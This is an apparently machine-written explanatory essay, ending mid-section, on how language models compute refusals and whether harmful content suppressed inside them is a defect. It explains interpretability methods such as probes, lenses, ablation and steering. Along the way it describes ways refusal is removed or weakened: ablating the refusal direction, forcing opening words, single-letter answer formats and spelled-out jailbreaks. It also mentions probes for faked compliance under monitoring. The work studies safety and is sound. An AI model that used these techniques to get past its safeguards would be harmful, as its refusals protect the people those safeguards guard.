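# Should harmful computations that a language model suppresses before output count as defects?

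## What happens inside a language model before it answers

A large language model is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece by a calculation over all the text before it. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. A user sees only the refusal, but researchers with access to a model's internals can also inspect the numbers it computes along the way, and can sometimes translate them into words that belong to the forbidden answer. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen1.5-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for help with a cybercrime that works by deception. The model refused. When they translated the activity of its middle and later layers into vocabulary, "phishing" was among the top twenty words, though neither the request nor the refusal contained it.

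The example needs some caution because the signal is faint and the model is not a typical product. Yang and colleagues chose it as an illustration from a bank of 800 requests, and they had trained this copy of the model on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it safety training. "Phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 word lists they drew up for the request, one for each of 18 layers at four points in the response. In a companion case, the word was "credentials", and it appeared in one of 72 lists.

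A harmful computation that a language model suppresses before output may or may not be a defect. It might show misalignment, meaning that the model still has harmful dispositions and has only learned not to express them. It might be a robustness risk, because an attack or retraining could make the model produce what it now suppresses. Or it might be healthy self-correction, because a system can hardly avoid a harmful answer without representing it in some form. Choosing between these interpretations requires some knowledge of what the numbers inside the model are and what experiments on them can establish.

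### From text to the next word

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer ones, or punctuation marks. "Photoperiodism", for example, may become several tokens. At each token position, the model holds an activation, a list of usually thousands of numbers. At first, this list encodes little more than which token is there. It then passes through a stack of layers (40 in Qwen1.5-4B), and each layer adds to its values.

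Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer has two parts. Its attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a component called a multilayer perceptron then transforms what has accumulated at the position itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as a sum, which in words (and leaving out some rescaling) is:

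new activation = old activation + attention output + perceptron output

Each layer adds to the sum of earlier contributions rather than replacing it. If an early layer adds something that favours a harmful answer, that contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something to cancel it. Even if nothing cancels it, it may carry too little weight at the end to affect the output. Such a model therefore usually suppresses a contribution by outweighing it rather than deleting it.

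After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. In a toy vocabulary of three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model picks a token, often but not always the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A refusal of forty tokens takes forty steps, and at any step a harmful word may have some probability without appearing in the output. A candidate completion is a continuation that the model is partly disposed to write, whether or not it does.

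### Concepts as directions

A single number in an activation is seldom informative because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for combinations of numbers, which they treat as directions in a space with one dimension for each number in the activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to one such direction. If so, how far the activation extends along that direction approximates how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

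For example, suppose the direction for a concept is the two-entry vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation is (2, 1). The projection of the activation onto the direction is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. For an activation of (2, −1), the projection is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The concept is five times as strong in the first activation as in the second, even though both have the same first entry, so inspecting entries one at a time would miss the difference in strength.

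Researchers commonly find a direction by averaging the activations on texts that have some property and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones and helps cause refusal, was found this way. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions as only a useful approximation. Some concepts follow curved shapes or spread over several interacting groups of dimensions, and even when a direction works, the model may also represent the concept in other ways.

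### What probes and lenses can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect activations and label each one, for example by whether the request that produced it was harmful. The usual linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which amounts to learning a direction and a cut-off. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

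It can be hard to tell what information a probe has detected. *PRISM* (2026) examined a probe that appeared to detect faked compliance because it could separate the compliant answers a model gave when monitored from those it gave when unmonitored. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the probe scored 0.96 for one model and 0.99 for another. But the same procedure scored 1.00 for both models when applied to refusals. A refusal cannot be faked compliance, so the probe was detecting which prompt the model had seen. Barez and colleagues recommend another safeguard, training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

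A lens translates activations into words and needs no labels. The simplest kind, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes the result as an estimate of the probability a word would get if the model had to answer at that layer, and the estimate is exact at the last layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used this lens to follow 17 refusals, all opening with the same apology, through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Sorry" was the top-ranked word in none of the refusals at layer 18, in 14 by layer 22, and in all 17 by the last layer.

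The logit lens works less well in earlier layers, which may hold information in a format that the final step does not fit. One remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's eventual prediction, with the drawback that it tends to skip ahead to that prediction and miss the intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues used a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. It estimates how a small change in a middle-layer activation would shift the final activation, at the same position and at later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand ordinary texts. If h is the activation, J the table of averaged effects and W the unembedding matrix, then

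readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where "norm" is the model's own final rescaling. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), the averaging means that a reading shows content the model could put into words if the occasion arose, and should not be taken as a prediction of the next word. So "phishing" on the list does not mean that Qwen1.5-4B was about to write it. The word might belong to a candidate completion, or it might reflect harm recognition, the model's representation that the request is harmful. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having a second language model assign each word a role, and it classed "phishing" as a means of carrying out the harm. But the second model was given only the request, its hazard category and the word, so its label reflects what the word means in the context of the request, not how Qwen's layers used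 it.

A list with no harmful words also doesn't show that an activation has no harmful content. The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they reflected the next token instead. The lens words for an activation, a few dozen at most, accounted for no more than a tenth of its variation, and the lens could not express the rest.

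### Whether the model uses what researchers can read

An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output, perhaps left over from earlier processing. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a model instructed to withhold an answer never gave it, yet a simple linear decoder recovered the answer every time from the token where the model declined. Decoding information from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output.

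Ablation removes an activation's component along a chosen direction. In the two-number example, the activation (2, 1) had a projection of 2, so subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. The model then runs the rest of its computation as normal. If it refused before the change and complies after it, the removed direction was contributing to the refusal. If it still refuses, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. A switch from refusal to compliance also needs checking, because the removal may have damaged neighbouring concepts. Researchers therefore compare it with the effect of removing a random component of the same size, and look for side effects on unrelated tasks.

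Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, because the added vector may act through a pathway that normal processing does not use. A direction found in one task or model can also fail to work in another.

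Gurnee and colleagues combined removal and addition in a harmless test. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the Soccer component with an equal amount of Rugby, the model answered "Rugby", so the lens had found something that the model used. Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, these swaps brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

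The same standard applies to suppressed harmful computation, which is an internal state that would make harmful output more likely if another part of the model did not counteract it. Because this definition is causal, a lens reading such as the "phishing" one can suggest where to look for such a state but cannot confirm it by itself. To confirm it, researchers need to weaken the counteracting part and check whether harmful output follows, then check whether it still follows when they also remove the suspected state.

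### How training produces a refusal, and what gets round it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which adjusts its weights to better predict the next token across an enormous body of text. That text includes accounts of fraud, weapons and abuse, and learning from all of it improves the model's predictions. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

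Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers train it on examples of good responses and on comparisons between better and worse ones. This is part of post-training, the wider stage that turns a base model into an assistant and changes its internal readings as well as its replies. Gurnee and colleagues compared models from before and after this stage on a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. Partway through the message, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base model. For the post-trained model it gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", so good training can produce alarming words in a middle layer.

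A refusal is a response that declines the request, and it can be highly formulaic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* collected 91 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I". A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a model in which running or skipping particular layers could change whether the answer was safe. For 62 harmful prompts out of 200, a danger signal was readable at layer 20 but the answer was still harmful.

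A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and others force the opening words of the response so that the model continues an answer it would not have begun. *J-Anchor* (2026) notes that forcing the opening words can suppress the refusal without fully erasing the model's internal signal of danger.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that precedes the final answer. The model generates the trace one token at a time, using the earlier tokens as input for the next. A company may hide the trace from users, but it can be read as ordinary text, whereas activations need a probe or a lens to interpret them. The trace may not report everything that went into the answer. A model that drafts part of a harmful reply in its trace and then refuses has done something different from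 one whose middle-layer activations merely decode to a harmful word, so deciding whether one case is a defect does not settle whether the other is.

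## How a model computes a refusal

A model could arrive at a refusal in two ways. In the draft-then-veto picture, it begins to compute the harmful answer, but a later part of the computation outweighs that answer before any of it reaches the output. In the recognise-then-refuse picture, it represents the request as harmful and goes from there to a refusal without forming an answer. The first is a clear case of suppressed harmful computation, whereas in the second the model may have dangerous knowledge but has not started to put it into a reply.

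A model could in principle plan a harmful reply and then not give it, because models can plan words before they write them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its computation down into features, which are internal units that often respond to a recognisable concept. When the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, and changing those features changed the line's last word. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

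Disabling the refusal can't by itself show whether a model drafts a harmful answer and then vetoes it or refuses because of the request. A model that can no longer refuse has to write something, and it may compute the harmful answer for the first time at that point. Timing is more informative, because under draft-then-veto the activations should contain material specific to the answer, such as a method rather than just the topic, by the time the refusal forms. A better test would be to remove that material and see whether the refusal weakens, as it should if the model is reacting to a draft, or survives, as it should if the model is reacting to the request. A mixture is also possible, in which a draft and a refusal form side by side and the refusal determines the output. To expose such a draft, researchers would have to weaken the refusal late in the computation, after the draft had had time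 to form.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, began by searching for the individual neurons and attention components that produce a refusal, and found only a rough outline. They then tried something simpler. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

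r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate direction for each layer. They scaled the candidates to length 1 and kept the one that best blocked refusals on a separate set of harmful instructions. If r̂ is that direction and x is any activation, ablation replaces x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

at every layer and every token position, so the model can never represent the direction.

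An invented example with two coordinates shows how the refusal direction is found and removed. Let the first coordinate stand for refusal and the second for the content of the request. Two harmful requests give activations of (6, 1) and (4, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new harmful request with the activation (5, 3) has a projection of 5 onto this direction, so ablation leaves (0, 3), with the content coordinate unchanged. If the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is larger than the second, it refuses this request before ablation and answers it afterward.

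Removing the direction in this example leaves the content unchanged because the two averages have the same content coordinate. If the harmful requests had also differed in content, the direction might have been (0.8, 0.6), and removing it from (5, 3) would have left (0.36, −0.48), destroying the content along with the refusal.

Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud and malware. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase, and used a separate classifier to judge whether it was safe. Ablating the direction substantially reduced refusal rates and led to unsafe answers across model families and sizes. For the reverse test, the researchers took 128 harmless instructions and set the direction to its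 average strength on harmful prompts. The models began refusing these instructions too. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

These results show that the direction helps cause refusal and that the knowledge needed for an answer survives its removal, but not that an answer existed before the removal. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, so the models could have used the whole computation to produce one. They also admitted that they did not understand how a model computes the direction from harmful text or turns it into a refusal. The direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or it might have no meaning a person could interpret.

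### Several directions with a similar effect

Models decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is too vague or asks a chatbot about its childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, covering safety, missing capabilities, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular.

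Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. At the strength the researchers chose for Gemma, every direction brought the refusal rate to at least 92 per cent on harmful prompts and 93 per cent on harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. A direction from questions that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, while one from safety prompts produced warnings about illegality or harm. When the researchers broke the directions down into features, they found a small set that many kinds of refusal share and many others tied to particular styles or subjects.

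The ablation results were less consistent. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing any one of the eleven directions turned at most 14.1 per cent of refusals into compliance, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets turned 81.1 per cent. The mixed direction also worked best in the other two models, with 87.1 per cent for Qwen and 69.5 per cent for Llama 3. This supports the idea that the directions share a core. But Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety-derived direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8 per cent they found when removing the same kind of direction from Gemma on the pooled set. The choice of prompts evidently has a large effect on what a "refusal direction" picks out.

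An ablation can also fail because another part of the model takes over the function of the part removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched two small models for sets of features whose removal turns refusal into compliance. They found evidence of backup features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

### Recognising harm is not the same as refusing

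The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it could reflect harm recognition, the decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends. Models refused harmful requests less often without these tokens, which suggested that the refusal forms there. The researchers therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

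The informative cases are the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, whatever the model went on to do. Those for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by behaviour instead, and the accepted harmful requests lay among the accepted harmless ones.

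To test whether the two signals do different things, the researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this test could not distinguish them. The researchers then added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" otherwise, so that recognising harm called for a word that sounds like agreement.

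In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a request about making a cake gets the answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it as "No". For a request about making a bomb, reversing the harmfulness direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

The experiment's harmfulness result is stronger than its refusal result, because a direction that merely triggered refusals would not push a model towards "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret. "No" could mean either that the model's judgement was unchanged or that the direction makes negative words more likely. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" in the bomb example, which fits the second reading better. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether "No" was really a refusal, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work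 shallowly, "directly eliciting refusal tokens". They left open whether models have any representation of declining to answer.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was right 75 per cent of the time, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar separation between recognition and refusal by translating a model's activations into words. The model refused 14 unsafe medical requests and answered 6, and the translations showed the same safety concerns in both groups. Refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading the request, but in all 14 once it began to respond. It never appeared in the 6 cases the model answered.

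*Refusal-Gated Decoding* predicted whether each of seven models would refuse from the last token of the prompt, scoring between 0.992 and 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The previous finding might suggest that the model decides only as it starts writing, but the two findings are compatible if the decision is present as a pattern of numbers before it is readable as words of refusal. The prediction may also rely partly on harm recognition, since models usually refuse plainly harmful requests.

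### From recognition to refusal

Showing that one of the two signals leads to the other requires intervening on the components that carry them. An attention module contains several heads, each of which separately draws information from earlier tokens. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identified some heads that detect harm and others that contribute to refusal. It then swapped the output of the detection heads between a harmful prompt and a neutral one, leaving the rest of the computation fixed. In five of six models, inserting the neutral output into the harmful run weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and the opposite swap strengthened it. The swaps accounted for 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the difference between the two prompts in one direction and 39.4 to 70.6 per cent in the other.

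This is direct evidence for recognise-then-refuse, because the researchers changed the harm signal rather than a draft of an answer. Other routes still account for a large share of the difference.

A model starts building its refusal while it is still reading the request. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used 40 pairs of malicious and benign prompts to measure where swapping activations affected refusal most. The effect began at the harmful word (such as "bomb"), peaked at the tokens immediately after it, and then weakened.

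*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested how much of what a model represents about a request feeds into its refusal. The experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and swapped progressively larger parts of the moral content of activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Larger swaps shifted the model's moral judgements more, but its refusals stopped changing once the swap included a single dimension for harm. In a less rigorous check on other models, Llama's refusals were an exception and seemed to draw on broader moral content.

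The link between recognizing harm and refusing can also be weak. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model that works in English and several Indian languages. The model detected harm in its middle layers in every language but refused more often in some than in others. The activation change that accompanied refusal grew mostly in the late layers, almost perpendicular to the harm direction. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 did not produce a refusal, because the effect died out before the output. Adding a harmfulness direction did produce refusals in the models that Zhao and colleagues steered, so the connection seems to vary from model to model. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) places a circuit that researchers can manipulate between detection and refusal, but does not claim to have found where the refusal direction originates. Because a model can detect harm without refusing,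 *HARC* (2026) proposes training models so that the two signals move together.

### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The experiments so far measure one or two signals at a time. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace the whole path from request to refusal in Haiku, a commercial model. They built a replacement model with 30 million features that approximates Haiku's computation, then graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked its predictions by suppressing or boosting features in Haiku.

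In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refused, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Mixing the two releases a toxic gas, but nothing in the request mentions harm, so the model had to infer the danger. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", and the researchers traced the computation backwards from the word "I".

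In general, features for specific harms, which respond to a dangerous subject in any kind of text, activated features for harmful requests, which respond when a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate. Those then activated features for refusal. For example, when a user asked directly about making a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Combined with "make", these activated features for making a bomb, then features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, they activated the harmful-request and refusal features, which made the model more likely to output "I".

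In the bleach example, the refusal depends on the dangerous fact. If a lens had returned words for poisonous gas just before the refusal, they could have been either the reason for refusing or part of a forbidden answer, and a reader might have assumed the latter. "Phishing" in Qwen1.5-4B could likewise have been the reason for refusing.

The researchers also looked for connections that hold across prompts. Using 200 harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals and connected strongly to one another. These features fell loosely into several groups, so the mechanism looked more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction. When the researchers trained sets of features on pretraining text alone, very few of the features were for refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training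 connects this knowledge to a general signal for harmful requests.

Haiku also refuses harmless questions when it lacks an answer. Its "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar people or topics switch them off. Haiku declined to say which sport an invented person played, but it named a seemingly random sport when the researchers boosted its "known answer" features. Because declining is the default here, the refusal doesn't suppress an answer the model has already drafted.

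The traced circuit fits a model that recognises a harmful request and then refuses, but it does not rule out a model that drafts a harmful answer first, because the method would tend to miss the draft. The graph is traced backwards from the first word of the refusal, "I", and leaves out features that contribute little to it. A harmful continuation that the model drafted but did not output might contribute nothing to that word and so never appear in the graph. The researchers also acknowledge that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are the successes. Their graphs do not explain why attention goes where it does, or why a feature that might be expected to activate does not. For instance, they could not say why Haiku failed to refuse sooner in a jailbreak where it began an answer and then broke off.

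### A harmless question that Haiku refused

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey found a refusal that did not fit this circuit. They describe it in the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which presents preliminary results. Haiku refused an attempted jailbreak that spelled out "bomb" as separate letters and asked how to make one. Chen and Lindsey expected features for making a bomb to cause the refusal, as they do when the question is asked directly, but the graph contained none. Instead, the general bomb features seemed to connect directly to the harmful-request features.

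If "make" played little part in the refusal, replacing it should not change the outcome. When asked how to detect a bomb instead, with the same spelled-out letters, Haiku still refused. It said that it did not give advice about creating explosives, although the question was about detecting them. When "bomb" was written normally, the model answered.

The researchers then traced why the refusal mentioned "creating". The model had already begun to refuse, and it combined the idea of a bomb with the need to name something it would decline to do. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", activity in the features for saying "making" fell to 1 per cent of its original level, and Haiku named something unrelated that it also refuses to help with. So the harmful idea in that sentence came from the refusal. This makes it harder to infer intentions from harmful words in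 a model's activations, because a model that is composing a refusal may activate features for the activity it is declining.

The initial trigger for the refusal remains unknown. Tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes, which represent the part of Haiku's computation that the replacement model fails to capture. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spelled-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku saw in training, but found no direct evidence for this.

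### How the answer format changes a refusal

Whether a model refuses also depends on the form of answer the prompt asks for. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took 3,668 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge, and made an open-ended version of each by removing the options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused a substantial number of the open-ended questions. They refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they mostly refused in open-ended form. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice versions was about the same whether or not they refused the open-ended ones.

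The instruction to reply with a single letter made Llama less likely to refuse multiple-choice questions. On questions the model usually refused in open form, this instruction cut the probability of "I", the word that opened 99.5 per cent of its refusals, from about 0.5 to 0.05. When the model was told only that the question was multiple choice, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52. In the open format, "I" built up gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice format, "I" never built up, and the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18.

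The internal measurements are stronger evidence than the lower probability of "I", which an instruction to print one letter would cause in any case. In the open format, activations for questions that Llama usually refuses had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with its refusal direction. In the multiple-choice format, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from below 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though disabling the ten heads restored only a small part of the original refusal. In Qwen, disabling heads did not bring the refusal back, and the difference in cosine similarity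 between the two formats was weak.

A model may need a stronger harm signal to refuse when it uses tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how strong the signal must be for a model to have an even chance of refusing. In five of eight models, all the harmful requests tested in ordinary conversation were above this threshold. With tool calls, the threshold was higher, and in each of the eight models some harmful requests fell below it.

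Refusals are harder to interpret in reasoning models, which write a trace before the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens at the start of the trace and found that words such as "Okay" rose to the top in the deep layers while typical refusal words dropped. This happened whether or not the model eventually refused, so "Okay" may only be how the model starts to reason, rather than a sign that compliance has overridden a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the trace also disrupts attempts to control refusal by steering along one direction. For these models, an activation from before the first word is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

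### Whether the answer exists before the refusal

A study of how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions comes closest to testing draft-then-veto. In the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues gave the model 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

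The model still kept track of the correct answer. In 93 per cent of cases, a feature for correct answers was more active over the right option than over the wrong one. But the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward no longer reliably attended to it, so the wrong option often went forward instead. The model did not select the right answer and then reverse it in a late layer, as it would in a veto.

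They traced the interference largely to one feature, which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature interacted with signs of harm in the text to reduce attention to the correct option, and suppressing it restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing the harm-detection feature over the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy, but boosting it over the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The team suspects that harm detection is spread over more of the network than the feature that acts on it.

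Neither picture fits this case well. The model represented the correct answer, but the interference came before it could select that answer, so there was no finished choice to veto. The prompt listed the options. An open-ended request might work differently, because the model would have to compose an answer from its own knowledge.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to recover information that models first refused to give and later revealed under jailbreaks. The probes could recover many examples from innocuous activations, without a jailbreak. A model can hold retrievable information about a forbidden subject when it is not composing a forbidden reply, so finding that information does not show that the model has drafted one.

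## Kinds of harmful content found behind a refusal

Researchers may find at least five kinds of harmful content behind a refusal. The model may recognise a hazard, store knowledge about it, have activations that translate into harmful words, hold a candidate completion, or hold an intention or plan. Several of these can produce the same words in a researcher's results, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

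Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email that tricks a company's staff into revealing their passwords, and the assistant refuses. The table shows what each possibility would be in this case and what would detect it.

| What the model may have | In the password-email case | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition: a representation that the request is harmful | The activations mark the email as a harmful deception | A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests with similar vocabulary, and a check that changing the signal changes the model's judgement |
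| Stored knowledge: information in the weights that the model can use in some context | The model can explain how such emails work, for example in a lesson for staff | Questions in a form that the model will answer, or the same request after researchers disable refusal |
| Readable harmful words: activations that a lens translates into harmful vocabulary | The lens lists "phishing" or "credentials" | A lens reading, compared with readings on similar harmless requests |
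| Candidate completion: a continuation that the model is partly disposed to write | The opening of the deceptive email has a real chance of appearing | The probability of that opening, and a search for details of the email in the activations before the refusal |
| Intention or plan: a represented result that shapes the steps towards it | The email opens in a friendly tone because it will later ask for a password | A swap of the represented result, to see whether the earlier steps change |

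Only the last two describe a harmful answer that the model has started to form. Without the first two, an assistant would have trouble recognising this request as dangerous or teaching staff to spot such an email.

### Recognition and knowledge

A probe for harm recognition may detect little more than alarming words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* trained a probe to sort harmful requests into ten categories, including harassment and hate. The probe scored 0.903 after the first layer and 0.937 at the layer chosen as best, where 0.5 is chance. The first layer can compute little of a request's meaning, so much of the score probably comes from the words in the request.

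*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) controlled for vocabulary by comparing harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words. The model refused every harmful request, and the harm probe scored these requests almost the same with alarming words (0.983) as without them (0.982), so it was detecting more than the words. The model also refused 59 per cent of harmless requests with alarming words, against 8 per cent of those without. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers had found the directions for harm and refusal to be nearly perpendicular, and took this to mean that refusal relied on something other than harm. They dropped that conclusion when they saw that the mistaken refusals of harmless requests had inflated the difference between the two directions.

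Refusal rates can't replace a probe, because they don't show why a model answered a disguised harmful request. The disguise may have hidden the harm from the model, or the model may have recognised the harm without acting on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these cases need opposite remedies: more or better safety data would help in the first, while the second calls for repairing the link between recognition and refusal. The researchers used a probe to try to find out which had happened in their own experiments, but withdrew the attempt because it had a defect.

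Stored knowledge is easier to establish, but it is weaker evidence of what the model computed during any particular refusal. The knowledge is in the model's weights even when the model is translating a recipe. In the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama answered multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics correctly, which showed that it had knowledge it would not give in open-ended form, but not that it retrieved that knowledge every time it refused.

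### Candidate completions and plans

The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. Suppose the assistant has a 1 per cent chance of opening its response with "Subject", the first token of the deceptive email, and the next two tokens then have probabilities of 80 and 90 per cent. The chance of all three is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7 per cent.

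Softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a probability above zero is not enough to make a text a candidate completion. Researchers need a comparison, such as the probability of the same opening after an unrelated request. The later factors in the product, 80 and 90 per cent, apply only if the model has already begun the email. When the assistant refuses, it never runs the computations that would produce those figures. A model can therefore be very likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started, yet have none of that answer in its activations when it refuses.

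To count as a plan, a representation of a likely ending must also shape the steps that lead to it. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article about the Jacobian lens, describes a test of this that Anthropic ran on rhyming verse. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the coming rhyme. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the represented ending was shaping the words that led to it.

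Researchers would run the same test on the password email by replacing the goal of collecting passwords with something harmless, such as announcing a holiday, and checking whether the earlier sentences change.

Even a plan to write a deceptive email may be only a plan to produce text. Before calling it an intention to deceive the staff, we would want evidence that the model pursues that result in other ways, such as trying another approach when the email fails. The model must also represent the user's intention to understand the request, so a representation of "steal passwords" could describe what the user wants rather than what the model is trying to do.

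### The counterfactual test for suppression

None of the five things counts as suppressed merely because it is absent from the output. The causal definition of a suppressed harmful computation can be put as a test. Let

- p₀ be the chance of a harmful answer from the intact model;
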